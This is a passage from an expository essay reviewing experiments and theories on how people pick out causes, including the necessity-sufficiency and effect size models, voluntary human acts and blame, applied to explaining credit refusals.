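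The models disagree about whether the frequency of the other factor matters when either factor alone is enough. If 10% of applicants had short histories instead of 60%, the missed payment's score at the either-fault lender would rise from 0.25 to 0.69 in the effect size model but stay at 0.10 in the necessity-sufficiency model. Kominsky and colleagues found no such effect in the game with the coin and the dice.

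Adam Morris and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in 2019 by varying the probabilities of both events. Quillien and Lucas re-analysed the data. When the outcome needed both events, people gave an event a higher rating if it was unlikely and the other event was likely. When either event was enough, they gave it a higher rating if it was likely and the other was unlikely. The effect size model predicts all four tendencies, while the necessity-sufficiency model predicts all but the last, the higher rating when the other event was unlikely.

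### Staying close to what happened

In the calculations so far, what actually happened has no influence on the alternatives that people imagine. This seems wrong for judgments about a particular event. Someone who thinks about how Alice's winning game could have gone differently is unlikely to imagine a completely unrelated game. Quillien and Lucas therefore added a stability parameter, s, from earlier work by Lucas and Charles Kemp on how people answer "what if" questions. For each factor, people copy the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draw a new value according to how common each value is. A factor that was present is therefore present in the imagined version with probability

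s + (1 − s) × its ordinary probability.

The value of s ranges from 0, where people ignore what happened, to 1, where they imagine only what happened. Quillien and Lucas found that 0.73 fitted their experiments best. For an applicant with both faults, this value gives a 0.757 chance of imagining a missed payment (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1) and a 0.892 chance of imagining a short history. Repeating the calculation with these probabilities gives the last column below.

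| Lender | Fault | Necessity-sufficiency, s = 0 | Effect size, s = 0 | Effect size, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-faults | Missed payment | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Both-faults | Short history | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Either-fault | Missed payment | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Either-fault | Short history | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

A positive s narrows the gap between the two faults but doesn't change their order. Its effect is larger when we compare two applicants. Suppose the either-fault lender also refuses someone who has a missed payment and a long history. Her missed payment was a but-for cause of the refusal. With s at 0, it still scores 0.25, the same as for the applicant with both faults, because the score doesn't depend on what is in each file. With s at 0.73, it scores 0.89, because most of the alternatives keep her long history, and in those the decision depends entirely on the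 missed payment.

The two models also explain in different ways why people care about both the particular case and the general pattern. In the necessity-sufficiency model, people imagine alternatives close to the facts to check whether a factor was necessary, and imagine a new case to check whether it was sufficient. In the effect size model, they imagine alternatives in only one way. Factors that were necessary in the particular case, or that usually lead to the outcome, tend to score high even though people check for neither property. Quillien and Lucas do not commit to the claim that people actually sample alternatives in their heads.

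### Tests with urns and flippers

Quillien and Lucas first applied both models to nine existing datasets, including one in which people rated how much each state Joe Biden won had caused his victory in the 2020 presidential election. Both models fitted well, and so did the effect size model with s set to 0. Most of these experiments involved only two causes, so the researchers designed games with more causes.

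In the first game, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs at least three colored balls to win. Two urns are hard, with 1 colored ball out of 10, and two are easy, with 9 out of 10. Participants saw someone draw four colored balls and win. No single draw was necessary, so the necessity-sufficiency model favors the likely draws, those from the easy urns. The effect size model favors the unlikely draws, because the player usually gets colored balls from both easy urns and then needs one more. If the game is replayed with the same odds, the draw from a given hard urn decides the result about 75% of the time, against 16% for an easy one. Participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 on average on a nine-point scale and the likely ones 5.35. Only 37 people took part, but the difference was statistically significant.

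The second game used a hard urn with 1 colored ball out of 20, a middle urn with 10 and an easy urn with 19, and the player needed two colored balls to win. When the player drew three colored balls, 191 participants gave the middle urn the highest rating, 6.52, against 5.52 for the hard urn and 5.12 for the easy one. A preference for very rare or very common events therefore can't by itself explain the ratings. In most rounds the player gets a colored ball from the easy urn but not from the hard one, so the result depends on the middle urn. The necessity-sufficiency model wrongly predicts that the easy urn would be rated highest.

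Quillien and Lucas then kept the rules and probabilities the same and changed only what the player drew. In this new version, with 197 participants, the player drew a black ball from the easy urn and won with the other two. Participants rated the hard urn higher than the middle urn (7.65 versus 6.36). A model that leaves out the actual draws cannot explain this switch. With s at 0.73, people mostly imagine rounds in which the player draws a black ball from the easy urn. The player then needs both of the other balls to win, and the less likely one matters more.

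Woodward thinks that s is unnecessary here. Three pairs of colored balls could win the game. In his reading, people first pick the most probable pair, which comes from the middle and easy urns, and then the less probable ball in that pair, which comes from the middle urn. When the easy urn produces a black ball, people set that ball aside because it did not help the player win. Only one winning pair is left, and its less probable ball comes from the hard urn. This procedure picks out the top-rated cause in both versions and is much simpler than calculating correlations over imagined games. But it doesn't predict how much higher one cause should score than another.

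A third experiment, with 545 participants, is harder to explain this way. The player needed at least one orange ball and one purple ball to win. One urn had a 95% chance of producing an orange ball, and two others had a 90% and a 5% chance of producing a purple ball. In one condition, the player drew a colored ball from all three. By Woodward's steps, the most probable winning pair is the orange ball and the likely purple ball, and the purple ball should be rated higher because it is the less probable of the two. But participants rated the orange ball highest, at 7.44, against 6.17 for the likely purple ball and 4.11 for the unlikely one. These ratings would make sense if people imagine alternatives close to what happened. The player drew two purple balls, so in most nearby alternatives at least one is still there, and winning depends on the orange ball.

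The last experiment used a pinball game in which a top flipper sends a ball towards one of two lower flippers, which may direct it into a winning bucket. The 357 participants watched winning games and rated how far the top flipper had caused the win. Ratings averaged 7.11 when the lower flipper that the ball never reached was pointing away from a bucket, and 4.95 when it was pointing towards one, so that the player would have won whichever way the ball went. The usual direction of the unused flipper also mattered slightly. Ratings were 6.10 when it usually pointed away from a bucket and 5.91 when it usually pointed towards one. The effect size model predicts this influence, but the necessity-sufficiency model doesn't.

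For the last three sets of results, Quillien and Lucas calculated how closely each model's scores matched the average ratings:

| Experiment | Effect size, s = 0.73 | Effect size, s = 0 | Necessity-sufficiency, s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns, both versions | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Orange and purple balls | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Pinball | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the first two rows are each calculated from only five averages, and those in the third row from eight. The researchers also chose the values of s that best fitted these same experiments, although they used a single value for each model across all of them. The evidence that people stay close to what happened is stronger than the evidence that they score causes by correlation, because the necessity-sufficiency model did slightly better with the orange and purple balls. Quillien and Lucas tested one set of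 formulas for necessity and sufficiency, and others might do better.

Exactly how people stay close to the actual situation also seems to matter. The researchers tried one version of the model in which people copy either the whole situation or none of it, and another in which they consider only the smallest changes, but neither reproduced the ratings.

### When the blockers stop both balls

Both models have trouble with a result that Gerstenberg and Icard published in 2020. As Woodward describes the experiments, participants watched animations in which two balls rolled towards a third, and two blockers either stopped them or let them through. In some versions, both balls had to reach the third to send it through a gate, and in others one was enough. Participants then chose which of two sentences better described what had happened, for example that the third ball went through the gate because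 ball A got past its blocker, or because ball B did.

When both balls got through, people showed the usual inflation and deflation. But in one version the third ball needed both of the others, and the blockers stopped both. Either blocker was enough to keep the third ball from getting through the gate, so the necessity-sufficiency model predicts that people will pick the ball that usually gets blocked. The effect size model makes the same prediction, because two events have the same correlation as their absences. Instead, people chose each ball half the time.

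One possible reason is that people think differently about events that don't happen, which neither model allows for. It is therefore less certain that people will, as predicted, credit the clean payment record when the both-faults lender accepts an applicant with neither fault. If they see the acceptance as the absence of a refusal, they may have no preference.

### Less certain causes

In the urn experiments, the rules were certain and each factor affected the outcome directly. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested causes that were unreliable and sometimes indirect. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C can cause D. Causes sometimes fail to produce their effects, and B and D occasionally appear without any of the listed causes. Each student made 56 judgments, some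 of them ordinary predictions, some about how a particular mouse might have been different, and some about which hormone was responsible for D.

The researchers compared four models. One used the stability parameter, and one ignored actual events. In the other two, actual events had an influence because people have time to imagine only a limited number of alternatives. All four models scored causes by correlation, so the study tested accounts of how people imagine alternatives and provides no evidence against the necessity-sufficiency model. The stability model and one of the limited-sampling models did about equally well, and one or the other best described about 70% of the students. The scores from these two models correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average ratings of causes.

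The fit was weaker for individuals, with an average correlation of 0.73, and no model predicted the full range of judgments. For a mouse with all four hormones, the two best models underestimated how strongly students would rate the causes, especially hormone A, which affects D only through B. Students differed greatly in how much they relied on what had happened. The median s was 0.26, far below s = 0.73, and some students had values close to 0. We should therefore treat s = 0.73 as a value that suited particular games and averages, and be careful about using it to predict what a particular refused applicant will say.

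### Inferring causes while choosing among them

Both models assume that people already know everything that happened, but someone explaining a real event often has to guess some of it first. Droop, Quillien and Bramley, in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), asked 284 people to explain outcomes when they could see only some of the causes. In one story, a contestant on a cookery show tries to make a main course and a dessert. In one version, she passes if she completes at least one dish that the judge likes. Participants knew which dishes she had completed and whether she had passed, but not what the judge had liked.

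Their model combines inference with selection. It first uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each hidden event is, given what people can see. It then calculates the effect size score (with s at 0.7) for every possible version of events and averages these scores, weighted by how likely each version is. For a hidden event, it also multiplies the score by the probability that the event happened. An unlikely event therefore gets a low score even if it would have been an important cause had it happened.

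Participants seemed to make sensible guesses, since the model fitted worse without its inference part. When both visible events had happened, participants tended to favor the rarer one. They did so even when one successful dish was enough, where the simple pattern from the two-factor experiments would suggest deflation. The effect size model had predicted inflation here, because each dish still needs the judge's approval to count.

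However, participants chose hidden causes 61.2% of the time, more often than the model predicted. Removing the selection part raised the model's correlation with the average choices from 0.74 to 0.78, partly because that part gave too much weight to the visible causes. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may prefer hidden causes because naming one saves the listener the work of inferring it, but they did not test this.

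A refused applicant who doesn't know the lender's rule or everything in her file is more like these participants than like people watching a game of urns. She might reasonably prefer to hear about an entry she didn't know about, even if both models give a higher score to the payment she remembers missing.

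## Voluntary human action as a cause

Both formal models score a human act the same way as a lightning strike or a colored ball, by how normal it was and how the outcome depended on it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that some human acts have a special status. Judges often say that they choose among but-for causes by common sense, and in *Causation in the Law* (1959) Hart and Honoré tried to work out what that common sense is. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) identifies two main principles in Hart and Honoré's book. One is that people pick out abnormal events.

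The other, which Summers calls the choice principle, is that people trace an outcome back only as far as a free, deliberate and informed human act, and treat whatever came before it as the situation in which the person acted. The act doesn't have to be unusual. In Hart and Honoré's example, one person throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames have almost died when a second person, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say people would call the second person's act the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire past the breeze to whoever threw the cigarette.

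### What counts as voluntary

Suppose a tanker driver carelessly leaves a valve open and petrol spills across a street. An arsonist then lights it to burn down a shop. He acts freely, knows the liquid is petrol and uses it for his own purpose, so we trace the cause of the fire back to him and no further, even though the shop would not have burned without the driver's carelessness.

The answer changes if the person with the match acts by mistake, under duress or out of duty. A pedestrian who drops a match believing the petrol is water is not informed, so the fire is traced back to the driver. A man who lights the petrol because a gang has threatened his family is not free, so the fire is traced to the gang. A firefighter who burns off the petrol to keep it from reaching a school acts deliberately and knows the risk to the shop. But Hart and Honoré count legal and moral obligations, like panic,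 as limits on freedom, so this fire is also traced back to the driver.

Hart and Honoré changed their minds about what a person must intend for a voluntary act to count as the cause of an outcome. In the first edition of *Causation in the Law*, the person had to intend that outcome. In the second edition, of 1985, they called this a mistake and required only that the person treat the situation as an opportunity for some course of action. An arsonist who meant to burn one parked car but also burned down the shop is the cause of only the car fire under the earlier definition, and of both fires under the later one.

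Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton objected that they had defined "voluntary" more narrowly than people ordinarily do in order to fit the decided cases. Summers replies that the critics offered no evidence about ordinary usage either. The experiments he reviewed in 2018 tended to support the requirement that the person be informed, but conflicted over whether the person must intend the outcome. Nobody had yet tested whether panic or duty makes a difference, so the answers about the gang and the firefighter rest on intuition. Those answers matter for credit decisions because the people who work for a lender mostly act under instructions.

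### Which link people choose

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of events that end in harm, such as a forest fire. Summers reports that they tested the bracken example and that the ratings matched Hart and Honoré's intuitions. Participants rated a person who fanned the flames as more important than wind that did the same, and a person who started the fire as more important than lightning. The lightning comparison is more informative because participants might have marked wind down for being normal, but lightning is abnormal and still scored lower than a person.

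These comparisons show that people give more causal weight to a deliberate act than to a natural event at the same point in the chain of events. Hart and Honoré made the stronger claim that after such an act, earlier events no longer count as causes. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people rate the person who threw the cigarette as less of a cause when someone else pours the petrol than when the wind blows.

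Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, studied how people explain an outcome when a human act comes early in the causal chain. People tended to choose the most recent event when every link was physical, but when the distant cause was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. So if rain causes a landslide that buries a road, people will probably name the landslide as the cause, but if someone sets off the landslide on purpose, they will probably name that person.

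How strongly people judge a human action to be a cause depends partly on whether it was intentional. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate events in sequences that ended badly, including one that involved an overdose. Participants rated intentional actions as more of a cause, and as more blameworthy, than unintentional actions or physical events.

People may prefer voluntary human acts as causes because a person who wants a fire is more likely to cause one than the wind is. Hilton and colleagues compared covariation, the contrast that Cheng and Novick used, with sufficiency, which is how likely the cause is to bring about the outcome. People's choices followed their judgments of sufficiency more closely than covariation, but those judgments accounted for only part of the preference for human acts. Summers also cites several studies in which people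 still preferred the voluntary cause when both causes were equally likely to produce the effect.

### Intended effects and the route they take

A deliberate act might seem more sufficient partly because people who want something adjust to obstacles. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, quotes William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. If a card blocks the filings from a magnet, they press against the card. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds a way around. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this property equifinality, meaning that the end stays fixed while the means vary.

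Lombrozo reasoned that if the means can vary, people should care less about the physical route from an intended act to its effect. She tested this with a story in which Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. While the ball is in the air, Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on the cord and stops him, and the music plays. The music depended on both women, but only Alice was physically connected to it, through the ball, while Carol prevented Bob from preventing it.

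In the first experiment, 64 people rated how appropriate it was to say that each character had caused the outcome. When Alice and Carol both acted on purpose, the ratings for the two did not reliably differ. When both acted by accident, participants rated Alice significantly higher than Carol. People seem to accept someone as a cause without a physical connection if that person intended the effect.

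To test whether Carol's wish for music just made her more noticeable, Lombrozo gave 239 people online either the deliberate version or one in which Alice and Carol have the same wishes but fulfil them by luck. In the luck version, Alice is so nervous at the thought of throwing the ball that she loses her grip on it, and Carol is so nervous that she loses her balance and happens to step on the cord. Across this story and a second one, the character with the physical connection scored 4.94 out of 6 and the other 4.59 when both acted as planned, compared with 4.75 and 3.88 when both succeeded by luck. Wanting the effect was therefore not enough, although the gap widened almost entirely in the second story and barely changed in the stereo story.

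In a further experiment with 64 people, Alice and Carol both throw balls at the button and Alice's arrives first. Alice and her counterpart in the second story received an average rating of 5.61, while the people who came second averaged 2.28. Acting on purpose did not significantly change the second person's rating. An intention can make up for a missing physical connection, but apparently not for having made no difference to the outcome.

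### Robust acts or responsible people

These findings suggest one reason deliberate acts stand out. A causal relation is robust if it would have held under many other conditions, and Summers cites evidence that people usually judge intentional actions to be more robust than unintentional ones. At the both-faults lender, a typing error that adds a missed payment to a file leads to a refusal only if the history is also short, as it is for 60% of applicants. A clerk who adds the false entry because he wants the applicant refused could also falsify the history if it turned out to be long, so his act would be sufficient for a refusal in nearly every case.

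This advantage adds little to a cause's score in the necessity-sufficiency model. If false entries are as rare as real missed payments and the applicant's history is short, the typing error scores 0.96, the same as a real missed payment. The clerk's entry scores about 1.00. Even that small gain assumes that the clerk would have given up if he had not made the entry. If he would have tried something else, the entry is no longer a but-for cause. The refusal then depends more on what the clerk wanted than on what he typed. This may be why people name the person in such cases, but a model that scores only the entry would not capture that dependence.

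The other explanation is that people are looking for someone to hold responsible. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that people blame other people, not physical events, so they must establish that an agent caused a broken window before they can blame anyone for it. That gives them a reason to keep looking for an agent after they have identified the wind as a cause. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2019) reports three experiments which found that people distinguish actions that bring about a wrongful outcome from actions that make it possible. Participants held the people who brought it about more responsible and gave them longer prison sentences and higher fines. This fits the arsonist and the tanker driver well, but both explanations predict it.

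Lombrozo's results help to separate them, because her first stories were about music, which nobody deserves blame for. But responsibility also includes credit, and participants may have wanted to credit Carol. Lombrozo therefore ran a second set of stories about parts of artifacts and biological traits, which either had a function or produced their effect incidentally. She concluded from both sets that when people see an event in terms of goals or functions, they rely on whether the effect depended on the cause and pay relatively little attention to the physical connection. A desire to hold someone responsible can't easily explain that pattern in artifacts and traits.

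But these experiments tested how much the route matters, while the forest fire experiments tested whether people prefer to name a person rather than the wind as the cause. Responsibility could still explain much of that preference. Sufficiency accounts for only part of it, and Summers notes that experiments in this field typically ask participants to assign responsibility to an individual. A better test would compare a deliberate act that succeeded by luck with an accident that would have caused the harm under almost any conditions. Lombrozo's nervous jugglers are examples only of the deliberate act. Their lower ratings could reflect either robustness or responsibility, because an act that succeeds by luck is less robust and also earns less credit.

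### Who refused the applicant?

Several human acts can contribute to a credit refusal. A single scoring model can express both lenders' rules by giving an applicant one point for a missed payment and one for a short history. If the developer sets the threshold for refusal at 2 points, the model applies the both-faults lender's rule, and at 1 point it applies the either-fault lender's rule.

Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a long history. With the threshold at 1, the model recommends refusal and a clerk approves the recommendation. The missed payment, the threshold, the model's output and the clerk's approval are all but-for causes of the refusal.

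Someone who traces this refusal back by Hart and Honoré's method reaches the clerk first. If the clerk can overrule the model, understands the recommendation and agrees with it, the trace stops there. If the clerk has to approve whatever the model recommends, or cannot see what the recommendation is based on, the approval is either not free or not informed. The trace then continues past the model's output, which is not a human act, to the developer, who chose the threshold deliberately and knew that it would exclude people with a single fault, though not that it would exclude this applicant. If a manager ordered the threshold, the trace may go back further, depending on whether an employer's instructions count as an obligation that limits freedom.

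The applicant's own conduct could also be named as a cause. She may have missed the payment because she forgot, because she had to choose between the bill and the rent, or because she decided not to pay. Only the last is clearly voluntary. A lender that reports "missed payment" gives the same reason in all three cases.

Two experiments with stories about computers give some indirect evidence about how people would choose. Lombrozo's second story concerned an ordering program. Doug orders pens, Eunice presses a button that would cancel the order, and Frank has already disabled cancellations because he wants the pens to arrive. When both men acted as they had planned, Frank's rating as a cause was only 0.10 lower than Doug's, although Frank only changed a setting. The gap was 1.08 when they acted by luck. A developer who sets a threshold on purpose might similarly seem more of a cause than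 one who sets it by mistake. However, Frank wanted that particular order to go through, whereas the developer doesn't know of the applicant.

In the other story, which Livengood and Rose describe, an unstable computer system crashes whenever more than one person logs in. Lauren and Jane log in at the same time, and it crashes. Participants rated how far each woman, and the instability itself, had caused the crash. One philosophical theory, on its most natural reading, predicted that each login would count as a cause, because logging in is a voluntary departure from doing nothing. The ratings went against that prediction. Livengood and Rose suggest that participants may have seen logging in as normal behavior. So people don't automatically attribute a computer's failure to a voluntary act by its users, at least when the users have done nothing out of the ordinary. In neither story does the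 computer make a decision about anybody, so both offer only limited evidence about refusals.

A feature attribution cannot trace a refusal to the developer, because it assigns contributions only to the inputs. If it compares this applicant's score with the average applicant's, her missed payment contributes +0.9 (1 minus the average of 0.1) and her long history contributes −0.6 (0 minus the average of 0.6). These numbers are the same whether the threshold is 1 or 2, even though the lender refuses her at one and accepts her at the other. A method that explains the final decision instead of the score would give different numbers for the two thresholds, but would still assign them only to her payment record and her history. Adding the threshold as a third input doesn't help if the comparison is still with other applicants. They all face the same threshold, so its contribution is zero, much as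 oxygen makes no difference when people compare days in the same forest. The threshold appears as a cause only if someone compares the decision with what a different threshold would have produced.

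## Blame, responsibility and control

People may single out deliberate acts because they want someone to hold responsible. A stronger claim is that wanting to blame someone makes that person seem more of a cause. Alicke (1992) tested this in *Culpable Causation* by giving 174 students a story about John, who drives home at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone and hits another car at an intersection. Depending on the version, he is hurrying to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents. Each story also included one other contributing factor: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign.

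The students first completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". John was named by 43 of the 87 students who read about the present and 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. They then rated how far he was the cause, from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.70 with the present and 6.50 with the cocaine. The average ratings differed by less than a point, but when students could name only one cause, many more of them named John if they had read about the cocaine.

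In another of Alicke's experiments, 382 students read about a man who poisons his business partner, either on purpose or by picking up the wrong jar. Students rated the poisoning above other possible causes, such as the partner's liver disease, by 2.75 points when the man meant to kill and by 1.94 when he did not. Whether the partner would have died without the poison mattered far more. Students rated the poisoning 4.98 points above the other causes if the partner would otherwise have lived, and 0.95 below them if he would have died anyway. Causal judgments seem to depend mostly on what made a difference to the outcome, and to a lesser extent on blame.

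### The culpable control model

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that people often assign blame partly in the reverse of the order many theories describe. In those theories, a rational judge establishes that someone caused the harm, asks whether they foresaw or intended it, and then considers excuses.

His culpable control model distinguishes three kinds of control: whether the person freely chose the act, whether the act produced the harm, and whether the person wanted and expected the harm. John chose to speed and his speeding contributed to the crash, but he did not want to hit anyone. People weigh these things deliberately, but they also react quickly and emotionally to the person and the event, and a negative reaction makes them look for ways to justify blame. They may accept weaker evidence, search for incriminating facts, or exaggerate how much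 control the person had, including how much the act contributed to the harm. This is how the cocaine could make John seem more of a cause.

A correlation between blame and causal judgments doesn't establish that blame influences causal judgments, because the two would also correlate if people first judged who caused a harm and then blamed that person. Mandel (2010), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, tested whether judgments of causation, controllability and foreseeability predicted blame, and found that only ratings of causal impact did. We would expect this result if people blame someone because they think that person caused the harm.

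Alicke's experiment avoids the problem by changing John's motive, but that change may have affected more than how much people wanted to blame him. The philosopher Justin Sytsma repeated the study several times and found that people also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. According to Güver and Kneer's *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (2025), Sytsma concluded that the original result is no evidence of bias, since driving ability is relevant to who is responsible for a crash.

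### Rival explanations and what they predict

Güver and Kneer give an example of the effect that the rival theories try to explain. Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps in front of him, and they collide. Asked for the cause, most people name the cat. If a rule bans rollerblading there, most name Mark. Alicke's model attributes the change to a wish to blame Mark. There are three other explanations:

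- Imagined alternatives: the ban makes people think about what would have happened if Mark had obeyed it. The necessity-sufficiency model is one version of this view.
- An ambiguous question: Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that "caused" can refer either to a causal connection or to accountability. People asked whether Mark caused the collision may answer whether he should be held accountable for it.
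- A concept that includes responsibility: Sytsma and his colleagues think that the ordinary concept of causing something is partly moral, much like the concept of being responsible for it. People who call Mark the cause are using the concept correctly.

The explanations are hard to distinguish when someone knowingly breaks a sensible rule and harm follows. They differ more when the person doesn't know they are breaking a rule, when the rule has nothing to do with the harm, or when no person is involved. The table gives each explanation's most natural prediction about whether breaking a norm makes something seem more of a cause.

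| Explanation | Person unaware of the violation | Irrelevant or silly rule | No person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined alternatives | no, if ignorance makes the act seem less abnormal | no | yes |
| Ambiguous question | no, if ignorance excuses the person | possibly | no |
| Concept includes responsibility | no, unless the person should have known | no | only if people treat objects as responsible |
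| Wish to blame | no, unless the person should have known | yes | only if people treat objects as agents |

Cases of ignorance are a poor way to test these theories against each other. Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips found that people who unknowingly broke a norm did not seem more of a cause than people who followed it. This counts against the simple view that breaking a norm is enough to draw attention to the alternative. But Kirfel and Phillips still favor an explanation based on alternatives, in which people don't see an unwitting violation as abnormal. The other theories can also explain the result, because ignorance usually reduces blame and responsibility.

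### Silly rules

Güver and Kneer designed their experiments around rules that should make no difference. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. One group read nothing about rules. A second read that the festival banned smoking. A third read that the festival banned going topless, and that Mark came in only his underwear. A fourth read that the organizers had asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and that Mark chose not to.

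After exclusions, 195 people remained. Each of the three violations, including not wearing the cap, raised their ratings of how much Mark caused the injuries. Ratings of how much he knew about or wanted the injuries were low and did not differ reliably between groups.

The researchers then showed new participants the story without a rule alongside one of the other versions. They also repeated both designs with a story in which Mark leaves trash bags outside his building, sparks from nearby construction work set them alight, and tenants are hurt. The relevant rule banned leaving objects near entrances. The irrelevant one required blue bags instead of grey, and the silly one required a special sailor's knot. The table gives each rule's effect on Mark's causal rating, in standard deviations.

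| Rule Mark broke | Festival, separate groups | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, separate groups | Trash bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Every effect was statistically significant when separate groups rated the two cases. When the same people rated both side by side, the silly rules had no reliable effect, and the irrelevant rule had an effect only in the trash bag story. Most people gave Mark the same rating in both cases once they could see that the cap or the knot was the only difference. Güver and Kneer conclude that the original effect was a mistake by the participants' own standards.

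This damages Sytsma's view most. If people were correctly applying a concept related to responsibility, a missing cap should not affect their answers. His best defense is that people thought a rule-breaker should have foreseen the accident. Further experiments found that people who knew the outcome considered the accident more foreseeable when Mark had broken a rule. But this was partly hindsight, and foreseeability could not explain the effect after a correction for hindsight.

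The results also count against the view based on imagined alternatives, because putting a cap on Mark would not have prevented the fire. However, participants rated whether "Mark caused the injuries", not whether his smoking or his missing cap did. If his odd clothes made Mark himself seem out of place, people might have imagined a festival without him, and so without his lit cigarette. The experiments don't rule this out. Samland and Waldmann's view fits the results most easily, since it doesn't require people to assign accountability sensibly.

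Alicke's view predicted the effect of silly rules, and blame ratings statistically accounted for the effect of every type of rule on causal ratings. But participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so this analysis cannot show that blame came first. The effect of relevant rules is also a problem for his view, because it remained large when participants judged the two cases side by side. In both stories, more than half of them still rated the cases differently. Güver and Kneer point out that some biases survive reflection, but people may simply think that breaking a smoking ban matters when a cigarette starts a fire.

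### Balls, paddles and outcomes that haven't happened yet

If blame explains why norms affect causal judgments, norms should have little effect when there is nobody to blame and nothing bad has happened. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, using videos in which two balls collide and one travels through a forked tube toward a goal. A paddle can block the tube. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause the ball to reach the goal".

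In the first experiment, the researchers told 275 people before each video either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to behave as it did in the video. People chose the collision or the paddle more often when it broke the rule. The effect was weaker in the one video where the paddle moved, possibly because participants had rarely seen it move. A second experiment, with 359 people, showed the paddle moving and staying still equally often. People again favored the event that broke the rule, but the difference between videos remained. The third experiment, with 365 people, varied whether the collision or the paddle's movement came first. People tended to choose the more recent event, which may explain the difference between videos, but they still favored the event that broke the rule.

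Telling people what a paddle is "supposed" to do might make them think of it as an agent. The fourth experiment, with 211 people, therefore used statistical norms. Some participants watched five videos in which the balls never collided, and others watched five in which the paddle always blocked the tube. In the test video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. Half the participants learned that the balls were objects moved by physics, while the other half saw balls with smiling faces and learned that people controlled them.

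The faces and the story about human control made the collision seem much more intentional. But participants chose the unusual event in both versions, and the researchers found no reliable sign that seeing the balls as agents changed the norm effect.

These experiments weaken the claim that a wish to blame explains all norm effects. Even anticipated blame for the outcome seems an unlikely explanation here, because a ball reaching a goal gives people little to be angry about. The results also weaken the idea that people hear "caused" as a question about accountability, since it is hard to see who would be accountable for a collision governed by physics.

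The fourth experiment provides limited evidence because it barely varied perceived responsibility, the factor that matters most to theories of blame and responsibility. The human controllers made the collision seem more intentional but didn't make the ball seem significantly more responsible for what followed. When the researchers added ratings of the ball's responsibility to their statistical model, the norm effect was no longer significant. Judgments of responsibility could influence which cause people choose, or people could call the ball responsible because they think it is the cause. Henne and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

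The philosopher David Rose has another answer for cases without people. According to Bebb and Beebee, he argues that people tend to see purposes in nature. In his experiment, people's agreement with statements such as "the Earth is alive" was related to their causal judgments about non-living things. This tendency may explain some judgments about storms or rocks, but it doesn't explain why making the balls more like agents didn't clearly change the norm effect.

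No single explanation fits all of these cases. The idea that people imagine alternatives best explains the paddle case, and also why a rule-breaker can seem less of a cause when another person's act would have been enough to cause the outcome. Blame best explains the green cap case. Both processes could be at work when a person breaks a rule that matters.

### Reasons to act and reasons to blame

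For both the speeding driver and the credit applicant, an observer can ask what made the difference, what could be changed, or who was at fault. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a cause to a lantern when it shows why something happened, a handle when it can be used to change what happens, and a stain when it marks whoever was at fault. Alicke used these metaphors to introduce his experiments.

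It is easy to confuse causes that a person could control with causes that the person is to blame for. Alicke told 290 students about Robert, who misses a concert after four delays of equal length, and asked for three ways it could have gone differently. For every type of delay, students mentioned the blameworthy version more often than the blameless one. In one group, 57 answers mentioned his speeding ticket, while in each group that read about a mistaken police stop instead, at most 34 answers mentioned the stop. Alicke took this as evidence that blame affects causal judgment. But Robert could have avoided speeding and not the police officer's mistake, so the students may have been looking for things he controlled. Another 117 answers said that he should have got up earlier, which he could have done but which hardly anyone would blame him for.

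A factor can contribute to a credit refusal even if the applicant neither controls it nor deserves blame for it, as with a short credit history. Control also changes over time. An applicant may have been able to pay a bill last year, but she can't go back and pay it on time now, so she may be blamed for a missed payment that she can no longer change. If the missed payment is a typing error, she is not to blame for it, but she can ask the lender to correct it.

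People also condemn someone less for an outcome if that person was coerced, an established finding that Martin and Cushman (2016) describe. An applicant who had to choose between a bill and the rent should therefore attract less blame for a missed payment than one who simply decided not to pay.

### Explaining only what the applicant can change

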